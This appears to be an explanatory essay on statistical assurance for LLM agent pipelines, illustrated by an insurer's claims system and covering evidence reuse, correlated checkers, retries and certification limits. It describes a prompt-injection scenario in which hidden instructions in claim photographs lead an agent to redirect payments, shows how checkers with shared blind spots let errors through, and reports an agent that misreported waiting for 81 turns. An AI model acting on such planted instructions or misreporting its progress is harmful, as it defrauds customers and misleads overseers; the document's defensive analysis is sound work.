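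Accounting for failure types makes no difference until a failure occurs, but a single failure can then change the result completely. In the paper's scenario, the assessor is 95% confident in the monitor after a long clean record and then sees one failure. If the assessor knows the failure's type, and assumes a minimum overall failure rate but no minimum for each type, confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because a good monitor might practically never fail in that way, and if so, the failure is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is not good. A calculation that ignores types leaves out this possibility, so it concludes that confidence can recover.

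If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type, recovery becomes possible but may still take far longer than in the calculation without types. After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, the calculation with types required roughly ten trillion more successes, about a thousand times as many as the calculation without them. An assessor who used the least favorable prior throughout, but with the coarse log, would have been dangerously optimistic, because the guarantee of conservatism holds only for the evidence and model used in the calculation.

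The gap is smaller at the insurer's rates. In the earlier example, one failure of unknown type raised the requirement to 621 runs. If the insurer knows that the failure was a wrong refusal, and splits the minimum rate of one in 10,000 equally between wrong refusals and other errors, it needs 759 runs. But if it can't justify any minimum rate of wrong refusals for a good pipeline, a single wrong refusal removes all confidence here too.

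Salako and Muhammad also show what to do when the failure types missing from a log can't be recovered. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible division of the failures among the types and reports the lowest result. With two failures and two types, that means three calculations. Recording the types is better, and this is easier for the insurer than for a carmaker, because a refused claim remains on file and a handler can decide it again. When a car's monitor brakes, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

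The results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings, and the model assumes that the failure labels are correct.

### What survives a change of model, prompt or tool

When an insurer replaces part of its pipeline, it can still use the claims it has collected and the handlers' decisions on them, which remain the right answers or at least the best available. But the old version's outcomes become weaker evidence about the new version, and how much weaker depends on the change.

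| Change | What probably survives | What the insurer has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New weather service | Evidence about how the pipeline reads claims and the policy | The Event agent's decisions, and what it does when the new service fails |
| One new sentence in the Amount agent's prompt | Evidence about the stages before it | The amounts on all kinds of claims |
| New language model behind all six agents | Checks in ordinary code, stored claims and their right answers | The failure rate, and the share of failures that handlers notice |
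| New kind of claim, such as burst pipes | The record on the old kinds | The new kind, from the beginning |

The insurer can replay 3,000 stored claims through the new version, using the policy data and weather reports from the logs, and compare its decisions with those that handlers have already made. If the two agree on 2,960, handlers need to look closely at only 40. The results count as new runs as long as the builders did not adjust the new version to these claims. If the new version requests information that the old one never did, the log won't contain it, and those runs have to use live services.

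### Whether the old record should count

Discarding the old version's record entirely can waste useful information, especially when the change is small. To count that record as evidence for the new version, someone has to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much this belief helps. In their example, a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver, and then receives an update. The second column below applies the same formula to the insurer's pipeline after the 173 clean claims that gave 95% confidence.

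| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean claims the pipeline needs | Further miles without a death the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 29 | About 19 million |
| 80% | 241 | About 170 million |

The old record transfers in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. If the assessor is only 80% certain, carrying the record over appears to require more testing than starting from the beginning, since the old version needed only 173 claims or 69 million miles. The assessor had strong direct beliefs about the old version's failure rate, but those beliefs apply to the new version only through the comparison between the two. Any clean record of the old version is consistent with the old version being nearly perfect and the new one unacceptable, so the record can't reduce the doubt about the update. An extremely long record even increases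 that doubt, because it suggests that the old version was so good that the new one has more room to be worse.

An assessor may ask why the insurer shouldn't discard the old record and start afresh. Zhao and colleagues say that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the calculations with and without it can be informative. The insurer can justifiably start afresh with 173 claims only if there are separate grounds for 80% confidence in the new version, such as a design analysis that covers it. Otherwise, the insurer needs the 299 claims required without prior evidence.

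*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reaches similar results for a change of surroundings. It considers a self-driving car that moves from conditions where 14% of scenarios are adverse to conditions where 9% are, with 90% confidence that the move makes things no worse. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence reaches 84.4% without an old record and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions. Beyond that, more old evidence adds almost nothing, and new scenarios raise confidence faster than old ones.

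Some engineers extrapolate from the trend across versions instead of carrying over the earlier record. If each version has failed less often than the one before, they expect the next to fail less often still. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the 2019 paper on 51 months of Waymo's data, which included 528 occasions when a car left autonomous mode. They fitted eight statistical models of improving software, corrected the models' biases, and estimated that a car would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next such event. They consider this kind of prediction useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. If the latest update made the car far worse, the trend would not reflect it until the next failure.

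The case for starting again after a system changes is that even a small change to a program can have any effect, whereas making a beam slightly thicker makes it slightly stronger. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems reached a stage where each further fix was as likely to make them worse as better. Language models add to the difficulty, because one new sentence in a prompt may affect how an agent treats every claim.

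An insurer with 10,000 claims a month can often collect new evidence from scratch after a change. If handlers can check 300 claims a week, they can rebuild a 1% bound in a week and a 0.1% bound in ten. For common failures, the insurer can therefore treat each significant change as a new pipeline, without having to argue that it is no worse than the old one. A 0.01% bound would take almost two years of checking, longer than most model versions last. Any bound on failures that rare has to rely partly on old evidence and on the parts of the design that stayed the same, and the insurer should state how confident it is that the change did no harm.

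### Extending use in stages

Another response to a short record is to limit how much the new version is used at first, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes for aircraft. The paper notes that Airbus's A320 series had already made over 62 million flights, whereas tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. No test program could support a prediction for the whole life of an aircraft type, but the initial evidence only has to cover the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then. Those months supply the evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

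*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turned this practice into a method for rolling out new systems. The method expands use as evidence of safe operation grows, while keeping the risk of accidents at an acceptable level.

A simple version for the insurer limits the expected number of wrong decisions in each stage. After n runs with k failures, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect a failure rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 clean claims, that is one in 302. If the insurer accepts five expected wrong decisions per stage, the pipeline may decide the next 1,510 claims without review. Suppose handlers recheck all of those afterwards and find two errors. The expected rate is now three in 1,812, and the next stage can cover 3,020 claims. If they had found more errors, the next stage would be smaller.

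The rule controls an average, so it does not protect against a rare catastrophe. It also depends on handlers checking each stage thoroughly, and a stage that falls in a calm month provides little evidence about how the system performs in storms.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, defend staged use on broader grounds. Traditional safety engineering presumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and needs no further changes. They doubt that anyone can show this for systems that rely on machine learning. They propose deployment once the expected level of safety is acceptable, even though the actual risk may turn out higher than expected, provided that feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty.

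The main objection is that the first customers bear that uncertainty, usually without knowing it. An insurer can later pay a $250 claim it wrongly refused, as long as it rechecks every early refusal, but nobody can undo the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under a 2022 US law, medical-device manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the two together. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalized in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts, which an insurer could adapt.

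| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the firm intends to make | Updates within the same model family, a second weather service; no new kinds of claims and no higher payment limit |
| Modification protocol | How the firm will gather data, test each change against fixed criteria, and release it | Replay of 3,000 stored claims, new planted errors, 299 fresh claims without a failure, and a way back to the old version |
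| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | A new model may refuse more valid claims, so handlers recheck every refusal for a month |

The plan defines "no worse" before anyone has an interest in a particular update. The firm commits to its tests and criteria before it sees the results, as it would for the number of runs in a trial. The regulator reviews the procedure once instead of reviewing every version.

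An insurer can follow its plan only if it knows that the system has changed. It needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the model version fixed or announce changes. The plan should also cover what happens if the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed.

The criteria also have to refer to the highest acceptable failure rate. If each update only has to be about as good as its predecessor, small losses can accumulate. Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by a fifth, too little for a short test to detect, would together raise it to about six times its original level.

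## Long pipelines, retries and accumulated risk

An insurer that replaces one of its six agents would like to test only that agent's stage and reuse what it already knows about the other five. Whether it can depends on how the stages' failure rates combine into a failure rate for the whole run.

### Multiplying the stages

If a run succeeds only when all m stages succeed, and the stages fail independently of each other, the success rate of the run is the product of the stage rates. When every stage has the same failure rate s, this gives

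1 − p = (1 − s)ᵐ.

Twenty stages that each succeed 99% of the time complete only about 82% of runs.

| Success rate of each stage | 6 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 95% |

For the claims pipeline to fail on fewer than 1% of claims, each of its six stages can fail on no more than about 0.17%. Rates that low are uncommon. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for automating clinical workflows, reports a success rate of 97.08% per call. If calls fail independently, a workflow with ten of them would succeed about 74% of the time.

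The insurer has test records for its stages but doesn't know their true failure rates. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derived an upper bound on a system's failure rate from failure-free tests of its components, without assuming that the components fail independently. For a pipeline that fails whenever any stage fails, the bound at confidence 1 − α is roughly ln(1/α)/n, where n is the number of clean tests of the least-tested stage. If each of the six stages has 300 clean tests, the bound on the whole pipeline is 1% at 95% confidence, the same as after 300 clean complete runs. If five stages have 3,000 clean tests and the Payment stage has 30, the bound is about 10%. They later used linear programming to find the best way to divide a fixed number of tests among the components of a system with any structure, in *Optimising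 the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022).

Testing stages separately therefore reduces the number of tests only when a stage is later replaced, because every stage needs as many tests as the whole pipeline would the first time. A new Amount agent needs 300 clean tests, and the existing tests for the other five stages still count.

This works only if each stage's test inputs match what it receives in use, so testers have to give the Coverage agent claim summaries that Intake actually produced. A run can also fail even when every stage does what its testers expected. For example, the Coverage agent might report a loss with the customer's own share already deducted, and the Amount agent might deduct it again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success at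 the whole task, and that agents often fail tasks even when they execute most tool calls correctly. Compounding errors explain part of this, since an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete only about a third of 20-step tasks.

### Stages that fail together

The six agents run on the same language model, so they probably share weaknesses. Suppose each of 20 stages fails on 1% of claims. If all the stages fail on the same 1%, such as claims with photographs too dark to read, 99% of runs succeed. If no claim causes more than one stage to fail, 80% succeed. Multiplying the stage success rates, which assumes that failures are independent, gives 82%. If the stage rates are right, this estimate may therefore be up to 17 percentage points too low, but at most about two points too high.

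*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multiplying the success rates of single subtasks predicts how often agents complete a chain of them. The researchers work at Postman, a company that makes tools for connecting software services. They built simulated business systems in which an agent has to repair failed requests, renew expired passwords or collect data spread over several pages. The agents attempted each subtask on its own, and then chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in the same simulated system. Averaged over 19 models, the success rate on single subtasks was 93%. For chains of 20, multiplying the single rates predicted 41.4%, but the agents achieved 74.4%. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were practically the same.

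Those figures leave out two of the 11 simulated systems, in which no model completed the full chain. With them, the success rate on chains of 20 falls to 61%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the grading. On the chains, the graders checked only the final answer, the final state and the earlier steps on which the ending depended. The typical successful run made 14 tool calls for 20 subtasks, so agents evidently reached the goal without doing all of them. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early subtasks in a system tends to handle the later ones. They can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, and an insurer that has to be right at every stage should not expect to benefit from the way the chains were graded.

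In 169 of the 219 failed runs on these chains, the agent brought the system into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. All but two of the 169 occurred in two of the simulated systems, so this was a weakness on particular tasks rather than a general feature of long chains. A claims pipeline that failed this way would pay the correct amount but send a letter stating the wrong one.

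The greater danger for the insurer is that a stage may fail more often inside a run than it did in its own test. The test starts the stage from a correct state, but in use it starts from whatever the earlier stages left behind, which may include errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred after 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something later contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

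The study covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents notice an error and recover. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues compared its results with human labels for 88 of them. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin of the error before the step that the human annotators considered decisive, which can happen because the origin of an error and the decisive step need not be the same.

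*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability fell faster with task length than it would if steps failed independently, and attributes this to a positive correlation between errors. That explanation is doubtful because, if the average failure rate per step stays the same, positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. A faster fall requires steps to become less reliable as the run goes on, for example because an early error misleads every later agent. The insurer can look for this by comparing each stage's failure rate in complete runs with its rate in separate tests.

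### How enforced checks turn errors into stalls

Checks between stages can stop an error before the next agent builds on it. Prifti and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how much these checks help. It has four assumptions:

1. Each stage introduces an error with a certain probability s, independently of the other stages.
2. Several checkers examine each stage's work, and each misses an error with the same probability v.
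3. The checkers share blind spots. With probability ρ, they judge an error as if they were a single checker, and otherwise they judge independently.
4. When the checkers find an error, the same agent tries to repair it, so its chance of failing again depends on how often it fails in general.

Without enforced checks, every error reaches the customer, so a pipeline of five stages, each with a 10% error rate, fails silently in at least 41% of runs. The figure is higher if errors in one stage make errors in the next more likely.

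With enforced checks, an error gets through only if all the checkers miss it. For c checkers, the probability is

M = ρv + (1 − ρ)vᶜ.

When the checkers catch an error, the repair fails with probability f and the run stalls. Each stage therefore adds at most s × M to the silent failure rate and s × (1 − M) × f to the stall rate. Prifti and colleagues illustrate this with three checkers that each miss 20% of errors and repairs that fail 10% of the time.

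| Five stages, 10% errors in each | Errors that all checkers miss | Runs that fail silently | Runs that stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforced checks | All | At least 41% | 0% |
| Independent checkers (ρ = 0) | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Some shared blind spots (ρ = 0.3) | 6.6% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Identical blind spots (ρ = 1) | 20% | 10% | 4.0% |

Shared blind spots hardly change the number of stalls but raise the number of silent failures up to 25-fold, so an insurer that watches only its queue of stalled claims would miss the increase.

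The advantage of enforced checks also shrinks as pipelines get longer. In Prifti and colleagues' simulation with ρ = 0.3, the share of runs that failed silently or stalled rose to 32% at 20 stages with enforced checks, compared with 91% without them. The simulation confirms their calculations, but the values of ρ, v and f for a real pipeline have to come from its own records.

Research on language models suggests that ρ may be high even when the checkers come from different suppliers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models that estimated quantities erred on the same questions in the same direction, and models from the same family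 were no more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more agreement between related models, and also between more accurate ones. A more accurate checker's errors may therefore correlate more closely with those of the agent it checks.

Forecasts and estimates are not insurance claims, and a correlation between numerical errors differs from ρ, so the insurer can measure the overlap itself by giving all its checkers the same 40 planted errors. Three independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would all miss the same one about once in 125 cases. If all three miss five of the 40, the second and third checkers add little. A check in ordinary code, such as comparing a payment with the claims ledger, has none of a language model's blind spots.

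Checks can also do harm through false alarms, which *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds to the calculation. Suppose a stage makes errors on 1% of claims, the check catches 80% of them, and the agent repairs 70% of those. This corrects 0.56% of all claims. If the check also raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct claims, and the agent spoils 15% of those by trying to repair them, about 0.74% of all claims go from right to wrong. The failure rate of the stage rises from 1% to about 1.2%, and the success rate of 20 such stages falls from 82% to 79%. The more reliable the stage is, the fewer false alarms it takes for the check to do more harm than good.

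### Why a retry by the same agent is weak protection

If attempts were independent, an agent that fails 10% of the time would fail four times in a row once in 10,000 tries. But the agent brings the same misunderstanding to each attempt. Prifti and colleagues describe this with a second correlation, ρₐ. In their formula, the chance that all R repair attempts fail is

f = ρₐs + (1 − ρₐ)sᴿ.

With s = 10% and ρₐ = 0.5, f is 10% for one attempt, 5.5% for two and almost exactly 5% for three or more, so further attempts barely reduce f.

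Even this is too optimistic, because the formula gives the chance that all R attempts fail on a random claim, but the agent attempts repairs only on claims it has already got wrong. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the repairs fail is then ρₐ + (1 − ρₐ)sᴿ, or about 50%. At ρ = 0.3, the share of stalled runs in the table would rise from 4.7% to about 23%. It would be higher still at a correlation of about 0.8, which Li and colleagues' repeated attempts at business tasks imply.

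A repair may work better than a blind repetition because the agent sees why the checker rejected its work. The gain that Prifti and colleagues measured on software bugs came from a loop with this feedback, so it can help a capable agent. A much weaker model, gpt-oss:20b, used up all four repair rounds on 47 of 99 tasks. It solved 14% of the tasks with the loop and 9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

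Wan and colleagues' results show how much retries can improve a model's apparent performance. Given five attempts per task, each of their 19 models solved at least 85% of the tasks at least once, but the share a model solved in all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. Choosing the best of five attempts would therefore hide most of the difference between the models. The insurer can do this only if it can recognize the best attempt.

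A retry may also start with changes left by the previous attempt. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for information through a company chat. It renamed an account to match the colleague's name, sent its question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. In a claims pipeline, an agent restored to a point before a payment can pay the customer again.

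### When repeated attempts are the danger

Some sequences of actions must never succeed. Suppose criminals hide instructions in claim photographs to make an insurer's pipeline find another customer's file, replace the bank details, approve a claim and release the payment. Each step may be very unlikely to work, but the criminals can try as often as they like.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much assurance a record of only failed attempts provides. They divide the harmful task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone and let it try several times. From these results, they aim to bound the probability that an agent completes the whole sequence within B attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

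The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases. If every fraudulent claim starts from nothing, a failure sends the criminals back to the beginning, and they need an unbroken run of successes. If the replaced bank details stay in the database, they keep that progress and can continue from there with the next claim. Suppose there are m milestones and each attempt succeeds with the same small probability q. When B is large and completion is still unlikely, the probability of completing the sequence is approximately

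- Bqᵐ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, because an unbroken run of m successes can begin at about B different points;
- (Bq)ᵐ / m! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, because the m successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. This formula also requires Bq to be small.

With four milestones, q = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the probability is about one in ten billion in the first case and about four in a million in the second. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 16. A system that saves progress at only some milestones falls between the two.

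Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts a model could make before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The test results support up to 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, and a more elaborate computer calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the results support only 10.

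If the agent's success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, it would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time. It would pass all four milestones in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Within 169 attempts, a run of four successes can end at 166 different points, so the chance of at least one such run is at most about 166 × 0.006%, or 1%.

Their calculations for other numbers of tests show how differently the two cases respond to more evidence.

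| Failed tests at each of four milestones | Attempts supported if a failure erases all progress | Attempts supported if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests supports about 15 times as many attempts in the first case and fewer than twice as many in the second. An insurer could therefore gain more from having its system undo the changes made during failed attempts than from further testing. If the system restored the old bank account details whenever the claim that prompted the change failed a check, the criminals would have to start again each time.

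### The assumption that the tests cannot check

These numbers hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, because it carries the test results over to real use. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

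The size of the error is easy to work out for their counterexample, in which attempts share a hidden condition. Suppose there are two milestones and the condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, where a campaign is a series of connected attempts. Every attempt succeeds if the condition holds and fails if it doesn't. Testing either milestone in fresh campaigns therefore gives a success rate of r. If the agent keeps its progress, the calculation gives a probability of r² for completing both milestones in two attempts, but the true probability is r. With r = 1%, the calculation gives one in 10,000, while the true probability is one in 100. In the claims pipeline, the hidden condition might be a leaked staff password that opens both the customer files and the payment system.

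Only campaigns that go through several milestones can show whether successes at those milestones tend to coincide. A test that starts from a prepared state in a fresh campaign succeeds with probability r whether or not the milestones share a cause, so running more of these tests only makes the estimate of r more precise. Even a long record of multi-milestone campaigns covers only the histories that happened to occur.

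Bishop and Povyakalo's bound shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The bound allows any dependence between components, and a harmful sequence that needs all four milestones resembles a system that fails only when all its components fail. For such a system, the bound depends on the total number of tests, here 40. At 97.5% confidence, the probability of completing the sequence in a single unbroken pass is at most about 9%, compared with 0.006% under the transport assumption. The second figure is 1,500 times lower without any additional tests.

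Some evidence suggests that the assumption fails in practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Prepared states may also be harder to work from than those an agent reaches by itself, since an agent that has found the customer's file has a record of the steps that led there.

When stages or milestones tend to succeed together, the whole sequence succeeds more often than the product of their rates implies. The product is therefore too pessimistic when the insurer wants every stage to succeed, and too optimistic when it wants the sequence to fail. If Wan and colleagues' chains of 20 had been harmful, an assessor who multiplied the individual success rates would have expected 41% of the chains to succeed, but 74% did.

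### What the log has to contain

Both arguments need records that a log of final results does not contain.

| What to record | Use in an argument from stage success rates | Use in an argument from failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The state in which each stage began, and whether a tester prepared it or the pipeline reached it | Comparing test inputs with inputs in use | Looking for cases where the agent does better from states it reached itself |
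| Every attempt in order, with its result and any objection from a checker | Estimating how often repairs fail after a first error | Counting B |
| What remained after a failure, such as notes, changed records or access rights | Knowing whether a retry started clean | Choosing between the two formulas |
| Each checker's own verdict, before the software combines them | Estimating ρ | Seeing whether one trick gets past several barriers |
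| The result of the whole run, which someone judges separately from its stages | Comparing it with the product of the stage rates | Finding campaigns that passed several milestones |
| Which runs shared a customer, account, stored note or model version | Finding common causes of failure | Deciding which attempts belong to one campaign |

The comparison in the fifth row most directly tests whether the stage records predict how often complete runs succeed. If the stage records predict that 98% of runs succeed, and only 95% of 1,000 complete runs do, the gap is more than four times the standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. In that case, either the stages do worse in sequence than alone, or runs fail in ways that no stage test covers.

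The log should also identify what produced the final output. Wang and colleagues searched 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that the model supplier's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An assessor with only the stage records could not trace the mistake to any stage.

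## Who sets the acceptable failure rate, and what approvals have required

The calculations so far take the highest acceptable rate, p*, as given. The insurer's 1% was a working figure. Testing could not have produced it, because it depends on how many wrong refusals customers should bear in return for an answer within five minutes. The insurer also saves money on every claim that nobody reviews, so it has an interest in a high limit.

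### A public number, then a test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. The developer then runs a statistical test that gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. After any material change to the system or its use, the developer repeats the test with the same probability and input range.

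Levy and Perl compare the first step, setting an acceptable failure rate, to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Deploying an AI system involves the same kind of choice, but the developer usually makes it without announcing it. A public limit would also let outsiders prove a certificate wrong, which they cannot do with a file of oversight procedures because it contains no testable claim. Levy and Perl want public deliberation on these limits and say that no major jurisdiction has begun it.

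Besides setting a limit on the failure rate, the authority would have to define failure, set the confidence level and decide who judges the outcomes. Failure rates in the claims ledger ranged from 1.9% to 10.4% depending on the definition, so a 2% limit means little until the authority chooses one.

Levy and Perl overstate what a repeated test can show when they write that it either confirms or defeats the original certificate. If a pipeline's true failure rate is 0.5% and the test requires 299 clean runs, two properly run tests would give opposite results about 35% of the time.

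### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a rate

For the test itself, Levy and Perl use two existing tools. Both work on classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories and give every category a confidence score. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often a small random disturbance, such as a scratch on a camera lens, turns a right answer into a confidently wrong one. These cases are often too rare to count. If one disturbed copy of a picture in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing none. RoMA therefore measures how close the copies come to going wrong:

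1. It makes many random copies of a picture, typically 1,000, and changes each pixel by no more than a set amount.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the highest confidence that any wrong category receives.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and tests again. If they still don't, it stops without a result.
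4. It calculates how many standard deviations separate the average score from a danger threshold, such as 60%, and reads the probability of crossing that threshold from the bell curve.

For one picture, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a 4.1% chance that a disturbed copy is confidently wrong.

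RoMA depends on the scores following a bell curve, but without the transformation they did so for only 1,282 of 10,000 pictures in Levy and Katz's tests. With it, RoMA produced a result for 82% of pictures in one experiment and 90% in another. In the second, the estimated failure rates ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. If the roughly one in ten pictures without an estimate counted as failures, as missing runs do for the insurer, the rate would be around 10%.

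A sample can also confirm the shape of the curve only where it contains data. A thousand copies seldom include a score much more than three standard deviations above the average, but a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to six. A thousand values from Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost exactly like a bell curve, would usually pass the normality test. Yet that distribution has about 400 times as much probability beyond six standard deviations as a bell curve does.

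In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) checked RoMA against exact calculations on small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance and found errors of no more than 1%. That accuracy is useful for a failure-rate limit of 10%, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate from one picture to a category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) took 100 pictures from each of ten categories, ran RoMA on those the network classified correctly, and averaged the results for each category. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

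The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the true average. For 100 scores that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it allows up to a 61% chance that the sample average is more than five percentage points too high. The researchers reported a chance below 0.16% for every category because they assumed that all scores lie within five standard deviations of those they observed. This assumption rules out rare pictures on which the network is very fragile.

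The averages also exclude images the network got wrong before any disturbance, which made up 6.3% of the ordinary test set. gRoMA measures how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, but the failure rate p also includes those initial errors.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to recognize pedestrians. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion hours of operation, and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. If ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs and pᵢ is the failure rate under that condition, the system has to satisfy

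Σ ωᵢ × pᵢ ≤ p*.

An operational profile gives the same weighted average. If glare accounts for most of the allowed failure rate, engineers know to work on it next.

They call the example a structured proof of concept. It reports no number of pictures, measured failure rate or verdict, so it doesn't support their claim that the method's statistical properties hold under realistic industrial conditions. They list a test on a real system as a priority for future work.

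Several steps between the limit and the test are also missing. The limit is a rate per hour, but the tools give a probability per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and somebody has to decide how many misread pictures in a row amount to a failure of the brake. The procedure samples only correctly classified pictures, so the calculation would leave out a pedestrian whom the system misses in clear weather.

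Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For scores between 0 and 1, it is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 billion billion pictures. At a thousand pictures a second, the test would take 73 million years. The zero-failure formula needs 4.6 billion pictures, which would take 53 days at the same speed. Counting failures would be the better method for a fast classifier if the simulated glare and scratches resemble real ones.

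### How far the method reaches agents

A language model can act as a classifier, for example by labeling a film review as positive or negative. Levy, Ashrov and Katz adapted RoMA to this use by creating up to 1,000 versions of each sentence, with words replaced by similar ones. Levy and Perl report that scores under such replacements mostly follow a bell curve after rescaling, but scores under random typing errors often don't. They hold that no formal certificate is possible in such cases, although RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in one comparison with exhaustive counting.

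Their remedy is to change the range of inputs until the scores follow a bell curve again, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing errors, and to mark the excluded inputs as uncertified. A certificate for a claims pipeline that covers synonyms but not typing errors would be accurate but of little use, because customers filing claims for thawed freezers make typing errors.

An agent also lacks most of what RoMA needs. It outputs a series of tool calls and messages, with no fixed list of categories and so no runner-up whose confidence could be recorded. The same input can produce different results on different runs. Many failures also happen without a disturbed input, such as a payment sent twice because the bank's confirmation got lost. Within the claims pipeline, RoMA would fit at most a single decision, such as the Coverage agent's choice between "covered" and "excluded", and only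 if the model's supplier provides confidence scores.

The insurer can estimate what RoMA estimates without assuming a normal distribution. It takes 300 past claims that the pipeline decided correctly, rewords each customer's message once, and counts how many decisions change. If none do, the insurer can be 95% confident that rewording changes fewer than 1% of correct decisions. This takes more runs than extrapolating from near misses, but it works for any output that a handler can judge.

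The first half of Levy and Perl's proposal therefore applies to agents much better than the second. An authority can set p*, the definition of failure, and the operational profile for a claims pipeline, and an assessor can then use the binomial bound.

### Aviation has a number but doesn't measure software against it

Levy and Perl use civil aviation as their model. It shows that an industry can agree on a very strict limit and keep to it for decades. Under the ARP 4754 guideline, engineers analyze every function of an aircraft, determine how critical it is, and assign it an acceptable failure probability, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour for critical functions such as flight control. The software must then meet DO-178, a standard that requires its whole development to be documented and traceable. Citing a 2011 paper, Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in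 software certified under DO-178.

That record is evidence for careful development, though. Approval under DO-178 rests on process evidence. Nobody has measured the software's failure rate against 10⁻⁹, which Littlewood and Strigini calculated would take more than 100,000 years of testing.

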